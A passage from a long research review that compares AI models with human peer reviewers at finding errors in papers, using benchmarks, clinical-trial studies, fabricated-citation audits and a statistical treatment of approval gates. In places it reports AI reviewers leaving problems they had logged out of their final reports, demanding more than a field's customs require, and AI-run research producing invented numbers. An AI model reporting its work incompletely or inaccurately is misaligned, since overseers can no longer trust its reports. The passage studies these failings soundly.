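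The low rates warrant some caution because the models that judged general issues agreed with one another only weakly, and no human checked their verdicts. SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics findings had also been through the module that later judged them, which may have made SKEPTHICAL's rate look better than it was.

### Why other tests report lower rates

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found much lower detection rates. It tested five models on 713 papers, each containing one error designed to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The models could list up to ten passages per paper, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, with 39.1 percent of the errors appearing somewhere in its lists, but only 9.0 percent were in the passage it ranked first. For the other four models, the top-ranked passage contained between 5 and 9 percent of the errors.

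The errors in *FLAWS* were deliberately hard to find. After a model planted an error, a fresh copy of the same model looked for it, and the researchers discarded the error if the copy found it. GPT-5 proposed 9,154 errors, and only 632, or 7 percent, passed this and the other filters. But the scoring was lenient in that a reviewer only had to point to the right passage, not explain the error. Xi and colleagues did not test reviewers on copies without planted errors, so there is no false-positive rate to compare.

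Tu and colleagues got results between these on full papers, planting more than ten errors in each. GPT-5 found 51.4 percent of the errors when it read each paper in one pass, and 62 percent when it read section by section with a summary of the whole paper. Exaggerated claims were harder to find than contradictions or faults in the method, and errors in the abstract were the hardest to find.

Detection rates are lowest when the model is asked for an ordinary review instead of a search for errors. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested a reviewer built on a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 115 papers, each in three versions with one logical error per version. The prompt asked for a full review with strengths, weaknesses and a score. The reviewer found 27 percent of the errors. The best of the other systems, which used a model about fifty times as large, found 21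 percent, and three other small models trained on past reviews found between 2 and 17 percent. An error counted as found only if it appeared among the weaknesses and the judging model was highly confident of the match.

| Test | Best reviewer | What counted as finding an error | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | SKEPTHICAL on astrophysics, GPT-5.5 on machine learning | Most of the judging models see it in the review | 71%, 81% |
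| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | A judging model matches a comment to it | 71% |
| Tu and colleagues | GPT-5 | A judging model matches a finding to it | 51% in one pass, 62% by section |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | One of ten passages points to it | 39% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, 8 billion parameters | It is among the listed weaknesses, and the judge is highly confident | 27% |

Nobody has run the same errors through all five tests, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap each difference explains. But comparisons within the studies show that the effects can be large. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, changing only the model moved the detection rate by about 50 points, and changing only the prompt moved it by up to 40. With the model and prompt fixed, GPT-5.5 found 80 percent of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 18 percent of the citation errors. In *FLAWS*, allowing ten guesses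 instead of one added 30 points. By comparison, the whole gap between ProReviewer and SKEPTHICAL on astrophysics is 44 points. The rise from 39 percent for GPT-5 to 81 percent for GPT-5.5 is a poor measure of progress because the errors, the instructions and the scoring also changed.

Alharbi planted some errors that a reviewer could detect only by looking at a figure. ProReviewer reads only text, so it would miss them.

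### Problems noted but not reported

As it reads, ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own questions and other notes. It updates each claim's status to supported, weak or invalid when it finds more evidence. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log, so Fang and colleagues could look up what had happened when the review missed an error. They examined 150 missed errors, 50 of each of three kinds.

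When the error was an altered result, the reviewer had failed to check the text against the table or figure in about half the cases. It would record a claimed improvement as supported without noticing that one number in a crowded table now contradicted it. When the error was in a finding, the hardest cases were reversals of cause and effect. Both "A causes B" and "B causes A" may sound plausible, so the reviewer has to work out which one the design of the experiment can support.

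By contrast, in 44 percent of the misses on altered conclusions, the problem appeared in the log but not in the final review. In one case, the log included a note that a claim was weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the review's only criticisms were missing baselines and too few ablations.

ProReviewer reported 27 percent of the altered conclusions. If the sample is representative, its logs contained the problem in about another 32 percent, so a process that used the logs could have caught more than half of these errors without further reading of the papers. The model's training may partly explain why it left out problems it had recorded. Training rewarded scores close to those of human reviewers and detailed, well-grounded criticism, but it didn't reward reporting every recorded problem. It also counted a review as complete even if the review listed only one weakness.

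A gate that uses only the final review would miss these findings. In the translation project, the reviewer might note in the log that 2.1 matches only one of five runs, but ask only for a second language pair in the review. The executor would then add the language pair and leave the wrong number uncorrected.

The simplest remedy is to require the reviewer to report every problem it records in its log, or give a written reason for dropping it. ProReviewer already rejects a criticism that cites no log entry. A workflow could add the reverse rule and treat a review as incomplete if it omits any open question or any claim marked weak or invalid. The entries have identifiers, so a few lines of code can check this. If the reviewer can't follow this rule, the gate can read the log directly.

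Two people checked 172 log entries that ProReviewer's reviews had cited and found that 13 percent misrepresented the paper, often because the model had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. The entries the reviews left out may be wrong more often. If any entry could stop the work, the gate would block many sound papers, so someone should first check each entry against the paper.

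A score would be a poor substitute for this list. When Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 plant more than ten errors in each paper, the average overall score in GPT-5's ordinary reviews fell only from 7.27 to 6.63.

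## Whether models catch errors that human reviewers miss

A project choosing between a model and a human reviewer needs to know how they compare on the same work. The model may find more errors than the human, or different ones, and its extra findings are useful only if they are correct and important. Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors, of which a model finds six and a human finds three. The human review adds nothing if its three errors are among the model's six, but the two reviews together find nine errors if they don't overlap. The human review is more useful if the model finds only misprints while the human finds that test data leaked into the training set.

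### Planted errors in clinical trials

Some of the best evidence on what human reviewers miss comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 of the journal's reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review. On average, they reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29 to 33 percent). Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

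In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, for which they repeated the task with 15 language models. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent of the errors in the old papers and the weakest found more than half. The human reviewers had found 27 percent. The human rate is slightly below the 2008 rates for major errors, probably because it includes minor errors too. None of the models had special training in reviewing medical papers, and their average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

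The models might have seen the old papers in training, perhaps with a discussion of the planted errors. Rust's team therefore made a second set from 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. According to N + 1, a Russian popular-science site, these papers contained the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of the errors, so memory probably doesn't explain its success. The new papers have no human figure for comparison, since that figure comes from the old ones.

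Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Anthropic made both judges and the highest-scoring model. The key limits the room for favoritism, but a judge still has to decide whether a loosely worded criticism matches an error.

### Why the human reviewers scored so low

The editors had not asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked on *FLAWS*, told *Science* that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair, since a model does not stop after finding one such error.

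Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, stopped early in this way in an earlier *BMJ* test, which had eight planted errors and 300 reviewers. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to provide more if asked. The editors never asked, so the experiment could count at most three errors for Greenhalgh, even if a full list would have included more.

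But early stopping can't explain the whole gap. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than those who didn't. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of deciding which patients receive which treatment. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't. The reviewers who didn't reject the paper did not think it had a fatal flaw, so they had no such reason to stop early. Doubling the human detection rate to allow for early stopping would bring it roughly level with that of the weakest of the 15 models.

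The reviewers' decisions were much better than their lists of errors. After the training, 76 percent of the untrained reviewers and 84 and 92 percent of the two trained groups recommended rejection, according to an earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). So people who found about a third of the major errors usually still recommended rejection. If only the decision matters, the gap between humans and models would therefore be far smaller than 27 and 96 percent suggest. These papers were unusually easy to reject, though, because each had nine major errors.

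The models could also draw on newer guidelines for running and reporting clinical trials, some of which were not yet in general use in 2008, so a human reviewer today might do better than 27 percent. Trials also suit a mechanical check because they follow strict, well-documented procedures. A model can check a trial report item by item against a list of what it has to contain, but no comparable list exists for an exploratory machine-learning experiment.

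The models reported faults in 14 to 29 percent of the copies without planted errors. Some of these faults may be real. The models also criticized unaltered papers from leading journals, including *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most often because the results didn't adequately support the conclusions. Such an objection may point to a real error that the journal's reviewers missed, or it may reflect a difference of opinion about how cautious a conclusion should be. Experts in the subject would have to judge each objection to tell which.

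Rust has said that leaving the review of medical research to humans alone is becoming dangerous and unethical, and that people should concentrate on a paper's novelty and wider context. The results make a strong case for including a model when checking the methods of a clinical trial. But they provide no evidence about how well humans judge novelty and context, because none of the planted errors tested that.

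OpenAI had made a similar comparison on computer code in 2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Those models are long out of date, but in later comparisons, too, the model finds more errors and produces more false findings to sort out.

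### Rating individual criticisms

In an experiment with planted errors, reviewers can't get credit for correctly identifying other flaws. Kim and colleagues avoided this limit by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the human reviews, and the pre-review manuscripts were available, so the models and the humans judged the same version.

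The AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except the publishers' sites, where they might have found the finished paper or its reviews. Each agent could make up to five criticisms per paper.

A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. If the significance was above 0, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, and the two human rows show the results for these reviews.

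| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. For GPT-5.2, this outweighed its mistakes. Its lead over the top-rated human in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads could be due to chance. The human standard was high because the scientists chose the best review of each paper after reading them all, which an editor or a project can't do in advance.

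The models' advantage depends on ratings of significance, which scientists agreed on least. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86 percent of the time but on its significance only 60 percent of the time. Random disagreement would normally hide a difference between reviewers, but a shared preference for the models' format, in which every criticism comes with quotations and comments, could create a false one.

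The percentages also favor short reviews. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and the models' averaged 4.2. The models could list only five problems per review, and a reviewer with that limit will leave out the trivial ones. GPT-5.2's criticisms were better on average, but the top-rated human on each paper made about twice as many that passed all three tests, for a total of 544 compared with 259. (Both totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it.) Because of the limit, this experiment can't show that models find more problems than people do.

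### Problems that only one side raised

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and find out whether the models and the humans had raised the same problems. Two criticisms matched if they concerned the same part of the paper and made the same point about it. For example, a complaint that a figure lacks error bars would not match a complaint about the same figure's colors. GPT-5.4 was right on about 93 percent of the 164 pairs that people had also classified, and the researchers corrected their estimates for its errors.

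Twenty-six percent of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 82 percent of these unmatched criticisms correct, compared with 84 percent of the matched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The correct unmatched criticisms were somewhat less important, with 58 percent receiving the highest rating for significance, compared with 64 percent of the correct matched ones. Overall, 48 percent of the unmatched criticisms passed all three tests. About one in eight of all the models' criticisms therefore passed every test and raised a point the human reviewers had not, or roughly one for every two papers a model reads, at about four criticisms per review.

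When a model raises a criticism that no human reviewer raised, another human might still have raised it, because human reviewers rarely repeat one another. If you take one criticism from each of two human reviews of the same paper, the chance that they match is about 3 percent, compared with 21 percent for two models. A single human review covers only 26 percent of the criticisms in another. If the matches were independent, about 41 percent of a fourth human reviewer's criticisms would be absent from the first three reviews. This rough calculation suggests that another human would bring a higher proportion of new criticisms than a model does. The high overlap between models also matters when deciding whether to use several of them together.

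Together, the three models missed 54 percent of the criticisms that human reviewers raised, and 41 percent of those that passed all three tests. When they missed a criticism, they had usually made a different one about the same part of the paper, since their criticisms had the same target as 83 percent of the human ones.

In reviews of a paper on simulating how molecules move, a human reviewer asked for a comparison with another simulation method that chemists commonly use for the same purpose, and asked whether the new method could speed up a more demanding type of calculation. An AI reviewer noticed that one step in the code had no safeguard against a known numerical failure. It ran the step on an input that could trigger the failure, and the program crashed. The human's points depended on knowing what other chemists use and want, but anyone with the code and some time could have run the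 AI's test.

Part of the gap comes from the limit of five criticisms. On a benchmark built from 78 of the papers, GPT-5.4 raised 27 percent of the best human criticisms when it could list five, and 42 percent when it could list fifteen. According to the model that judged them, 95 percent of its own criticisms still passed all three tests. Newer models didn't close the gap. With a limit of five, GPT-5.4 covered fewer of the human criticisms than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.7 covered about as many as Opus 4.5.

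### Harsh reviewers and careful readers

The scientists who rated the criticisms also wrote comments, 260 of which describe a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a model had treated normal practice in a field as a fault. On a particle-physics paper from CERN, GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis because the paper didn't list certain fitted values. The expert agreed the values were missing, but explained that the collaboration keeps such material internal and nobody expects the authors to publish it. In another 46 comments, the scientists complained of demands that were too harsh or went beyond the paper's scope.

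In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the paper contained something a model had called missing. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper gave an equation to correct for that bias and explained it over several lines. Kim and colleagues blame the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it replaces the text with a summary, which can leave out details like this one. In other comments, scientists complained that the three models repeated one another or wrote long reviews without saying what the authors should change. In nine comments, they said that a model had cited evidence from after the manuscript's release.

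At a gate, the executor can fairly easily refute a false claim that something is missing by citing the lines that contain it. A dispute over whether an accurate criticism matters is harder to settle. A model that doesn't know a field's customs could block a paper over something no specialist minds. But the scientists judged by the customs of their own fields, and an outsider who objects to a custom is sometimes right. For example, many readers would like to have the fitted values from CERN.

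The scientists wrote 132 comments about the models' strengths, most often praising their attention to statistics and method (45 comments) and their reading of the submitted code (28). In a paper on using neural networks to model solids, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in the text with the printed algorithm and the code, and found that a reader couldn't tell which version the researchers had used. No other reviewer of that paper, human or model, had checked this. The expert was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too much time. Many of the errors that human reviewers miss may be ones that a specialist could have found with more time.

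### Reviews that readers prefer

An editor may prefer one review to another without knowing which found more errors. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers, written between 2019 and 2026, with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, the human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before researchers submit them to a journal. The papers ranged from statistical analyses to purely qualitative studies.

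GPT-5.5, used as a judge, selected the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87 percent of the time in a random sample of ten pairs. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory, and figures and tables. King, whose institute created rapidPeer, had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing and now says the organization will have to change what it does. He and Worthington are unlikely to have biased the comparison toward the models.

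Models that judge text have known biases, including a preference for longer answers, so GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict may reflect style as much as substance. The editors' verdict is better evidence, but if each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgments on only ten papers. In a sample that small, a few unusually weak human reviews would make a large difference.

In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave calls King and Worthington's paper provocative but thinks it overclaims and doesn't establish its headline results. Musgrave also gave the paper to Claude Opus 5.5, using King and Worthington's own reviewing prompt, and received a generally critical report that recommended major revision. Anyone who accepts their conclusion about AI reviews has some reason to take this one seriously. Musgrave also worries that a prompt fixes the standards of whoever wrote it, which could make a discipline's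 dominant views permanent. King and Worthington share part of this concern and warn that AI reviews might push papers toward conventional arguments.

Whatever the true preference rate is, it doesn't measure how many errors a review found. A reader who doesn't check the criticisms against the paper can easily prefer a well-organized review with a false criticism to a blunt one that identifies the fatal flaw. When scientists in Kim and colleagues' study checked reviewers' criticisms, the models were less accurate than the best humans. Greenhalgh's review correctly told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, but it would have rated badly for completeness.

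### Errors in published papers

If a model finds a real error in a published paper, the error has usually got past several human reviewers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the machine-learning journal *TMLR*. They asked one copy of GPT-5 to search each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second copy checked each reported mistake, removed the ones it considered false alarms, and marked those that might be substantive. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of opinion such as novelty, writing quality and the design of the experiments.

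The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99 percent of papers. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Just over half of the reported mistakes were in mathematics.

The researchers themselves checked all 316 mistakes that the system reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. They had picked the 60 at random from papers with at least one possibly substantive mistake, so the figure may not apply to the rest. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60 percent of them. If both rates held for ordinary papers, about five of the 5.9 mistakes reported in an average NeurIPS 2025 paper would be real, and the system would have missed another three.

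The increase over time has several possible causes. Recent papers are longer, and the conference now requires appendices in the same file. To test whether length explained the increase, Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of errors still rose. But those ten pages may contain more mathematics than they used to, which would give authors more chances to make mistakes even if they were as careful as before.

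The human reviewers did not necessarily overlook every mistake the system found. The system read the published versions, which often include material that authors added after the reviews. A reviewer may also have noticed a wrong equation number and decided not to mention it.

### Small mistakes and wrong conclusions

A count of mistakes doesn't show how many conclusions are wrong, because a paper can contain six mistakes and still reach the right conclusions, or be worthless because of one.

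Bianchi and colleagues therefore separated minor mistakes from potentially substantive ones. They judged 86 of the 263 mistakes they confirmed, or about a third, to be substantive. The share in ordinary papers is presumably lower, because they had selected these papers on the basis that the system reported a substantive mistake in them. The system marked 76 of the 263 as substantive, including 62 of the researchers' 86. It is therefore a fairly good first filter, but it would miss more than a quarter of the mistakes that people consider serious.

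A mistake counts as substantive if it could change a result or its interpretation, or if it could merely confuse a typical reader, so a paper with a substantive mistake may still reach the right conclusion. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The researchers counted this as substantive because it could mislead readers, though the experiment may have used the right data. In another example, a proof took a step that its assumptions didn't justify, but the theorem might still be true with a better proof or an extra condition. The system flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in about 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers, which is a reason to look at those papers again but doesn't show how many reached false conclusions.

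The mistake may also be in the report rather than the research. The journalist who covered Rust's study for N + 1 points out that a paper on a clinical trial can describe a procedure badly even though the researchers carried it out well.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* offers a harder test, using errors that did matter. Its benchmark, SPOT, consists of 83 published papers with 91 errors that had passed human review but were serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The papers' own authors helped to confirm the errors. None of the models tested in 2025 found more than about 21 percent of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rate today could be much higher. But a model of that period could report several objective mistakes in almost any paper and still miss most of the ones that had led to corrections and retractions.

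Rerunning published experiments comes closer to testing their conclusions. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, and try to reproduce them. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34, and more than 80 percent of the claims in eight. But an agent can also fail because it lacks the computing power, misreads the instructions or writes faulty code, so somebody has to investigate each failure before blaming the paper.

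When a model disagrees with a trusted source, checking the original evidence can show which is wrong. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that an AI model's predicted boiling points kept disagreeing with a standard reference database more than 75 years old. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found errors in database values that people had relied on for decades.

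### Citations to papers that do not exist

A fabricated citation is easier to confirm than a flaw in an argument, because confirming it only requires checking whether the cited work exists. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 of the more than 4,800 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1% of them. The conference's reviewers had passed all of those papers. The organizers responded that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

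The problem also occurs in biomedicine. Maxim Topaz of the Columbia School of Nursing led an audit of millions of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, which found more than 4,000 citations to nonexistent research in nearly 3,000 papers. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the number of such citations had grown twelvefold in three years, and no journal had corrected or retracted any of them. Topaz began the work after an AI app inserted a fake citation into one of his manuscripts. The citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

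Human reviewers miss these citations because few reviewers look up every reference, and the fakes look real. A model that relies on its memory doesn't look them up either, and may accept a fake because its title is plausible. A program that searches a database for each reference is better at catching fakes than either, and passes only the references it can't find to a person or a model. As the NeurIPS organizers pointed out, a paper's conclusions may still hold without one of its references. But if a statement's only source doesn't exist, the statement is unsupported, and in medicine it could end up in the guidelines that doctors follow.

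### Reports from authors

Authors know their own work, so they can often tell quickly whether a model has found a real error. Qazinform cites a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026. Of these, 35 percent said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31 percent said that its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submitting.

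The organizers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave all 22,977 main-track submissions an AI review. Kim and colleagues report that authors and committee members who answered surveys found these reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews in some respects, including technical accuracy and research suggestions.

People's impressions of accuracy are weaker evidence than checks of individual criticisms, and authors can't report errors that both they and the tool missed. The ICML answers are more concrete, since an author who corrects a wrong number has usually confirmed that it was wrong. But authors used that tool before submission, so their answers don't show whether human reviewers would have missed the same errors.

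## How much an approval should change belief in the work

Recall and the false rejection rate describe how a reviewer treats work already known to be flawed or sound. A project team has the reviewer's decision and needs to infer from it whether the work is flawed. To do that, the team also needs to know how much of the work reaching the reviewer is flawed.

Let p be the share of artifacts that are flawed before review, r the reviewer's recall (the share of flawed artifacts it refuses), and f its false rejection rate (the share of sound artifacts it refuses). Of all artifacts, a share p(1 − r) is flawed but approved, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is sound and approved. The probability that an approved artifact is flawed is the first share divided by the sum of both:

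P(flawed, given approval) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In an illustrative case, 30 percent of artifacts are flawed (p = 0.3), and the reviewer refuses 60 percent of the flawed ones (r = 0.6) and 10 percent of the sound ones (f = 0.1). Of every 1,000 artifacts, 300 are flawed, and the reviewer approves 120 of them. It also approves 630 of the 700 sound ones. So 120 of the 750 approved artifacts are flawed, or 16 percent. Of the 250 it refuses, 180 are flawed, or 72 percent.

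The same reviewer supports quite different conclusions in other settings.

| Share flawed before review (p) | Flawed, given approval | Flawed, given refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 93% |

If 70 percent of the work is flawed, an approved artifact is still slightly more likely to be flawed than sound. If only 5 percent is flawed, about three-quarters of the refusals are mistakes. The same problem arises with medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the more common a disease is, the less confidently a negative result can rule it out.

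In each row, approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − r)/(1 − f), or 0.44, and refusal multiplies them by r/f, or 6. This reviewer's refusals are therefore much more informative than its approvals. To make approvals more informative, a project has to raise recall. With p = 0.3, raising r to 0.95 would cut the share of approved artifacts that are flawed from 16 to 2 percent, whereas halving f would cut it only to 15 percent.

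Two of these quantities have names in research on *selective classification*, which studies systems that may decline to answer. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines *coverage* as the share of cases a system accepts and *selective risk* as the error rate among those cases. In the first example, coverage is 75 percent and selective risk is 16 percent. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, a term that also fits a flaw the reviewer approves.

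### Realistic values of p

For AI-run research, p = 0.3 may be optimistic. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites one evaluation in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In another, 34.2 percent of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output, though the testers had designed those tasks to tempt the systems into misconduct. None of these figures is a general error rate, and seven manuscripts is a tiny sample.

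When the artifact is a single reference, p can be very low. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check whether citations are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48 percent of the false references and 5 percent of the valid ones. If 2 percent of references were false, only about 16 percent of its flags would be correct. This was the best result among the checkers developed independently of the benchmark. An unflagged reference would still have a 1.1 percent chance of being false, compared with 2 percent before the check.

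The formula assumes that r and f stay fixed when p changes, which may not be realistic. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests. In about a third of them, a test's accuracy varied with how common the condition was. A research team that makes more errors may also make more obvious ones, which would raise r.

### Two approvals, five gates

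Requiring a second approval can reduce the 16 percent share of flawed work among approved artifacts, but the size of the reduction depends on how often the two reviewers make the same errors. If their errors are independent, both approve a flawed artifact with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and a sound one with probability 0.9² = 0.81. With p = 0.3, the share of flawed work among artifacts with two approvals falls to about 8 percent. If the reviewers always make the same errors, the share stays at 16 percent.

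Real reviewers probably fall between these cases. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both miss a flaw with probability (1 − r)² + ρr(1 − r). Replacing r with f gives the probability that both approve sound work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured average correlations of about 0.4 to 0.56 in groups of frontier models choosing the better of two answers. At those correlations, 11 to 13 percent of the work approved by both reviewers would be flawed.

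Adding gates also means refusing more sound work. If each gate falsely refuses sound work 10 percent of the time (f = 0.1) and errors are independent, a sound project has a 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, chance of passing five gates without a false refusal. For 90 percent of sound projects to do so, f must be at most about 0.02 at each gate. A false refusal usually leads to another round of revision rather than the loss of the whole project, but the executor may damage good work while trying to fix a fault that isn't there.

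Some automated checkers have much higher false rejection rates. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents, and these programs accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions, depending on the model. Even at 70 percent, a sound project would pass five independent checks only 17 percent of the time.

### When a possible flaw justifies blocking

The probability of a flaw doesn't settle whether to block. Let q be that probability after the review, C_b the cost of blocking sound work, and C_m the cost of passing flawed work. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_b, and passing has an expected cost of qC_m. Blocking is cheaper when qC_m is greater than (1 − q)C_b, which means when

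q > C_b / (C_b + C_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of this threshold. It implies that blocking can be right even when the work is probably sound, just as a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines. Here, C_b is the extra cost of blocking a sound artifact instead of passing it, and C_m is the extra cost of passing a flawed one instead of blocking it.

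If a flawed pilot experiment would waste $50 of computing, and blocking a sound one would cost the team $150 in lost time, the team should block only when the probability of a flaw is above 150/(50 + 150), or 75 percent. For a published claim that a safety measure works, passing a false claim might be 19 times as harmful as delaying a true one, because people could rely on a safeguard that fails. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 percent.

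With p = 0.3, the example reviewer's verdict would not change either decision. The pilot should go ahead even after a refusal, because 72 percent is below its threshold of 75 percent. The safety claim should wait even after an approval, because 16 percent is above its threshold of 5 percent. Two independent approvals would lower the figure only to 8 percent.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets similar thresholds for medical tests, one for when to test and another for when to treat without testing. This reviewer's verdict can change the decision about the safety claim only if p is between about 1 and 11 percent, and the decision about the pilot only if p is between about 33 and 87 percent. Outside those ranges, the review is still useful if it produces a specific finding that somebody can check, such as a leak of test data, because a confirmed leak is much stronger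 evidence than a verdict of "refuse".

Teams may find it hard to say how bad a false safety claim would be. They can instead ask how likely a flaw would have to be before they stopped the work. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A team that would publish a safety claim with a 20 percent chance of a flaw is treating a false claim as at most four times as bad as holding back a sound one, and may decide on reflection that four is far too low.

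### A stated confidence of 0.9

Many reviewers can give a confidence along with their decision. If a reviewer approves a table with a confidence of 0.9, setting q to 0.1 and comparing it with the threshold is justified only if the reviewer is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of the verdicts it gives with that confidence are right. The 0.9 can't stand in for r or 1 − f, because those are rates measured over many artifacts.

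*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent. Subtracting nine points from each stated confidence would not fix this, because the gap depended on difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting how long people live, the models' average confidence was 34 percent and their chance of being right was under 10 percent. On easy tests, they were often underconfident.

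A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Of the 15 models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

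The evidence from reviewing is no more encouraging than the evidence from those multiple-choice questions. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), models that scored papers stated confidences of 0.7 to 1.0 whether their scores were about right or eight to ten points too high. They were more confident when given the full text instead of the abstract, but still made large errors. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that the models that missed the fewest relevant papers in a literature search often had some of the worst-calibrated confidence.

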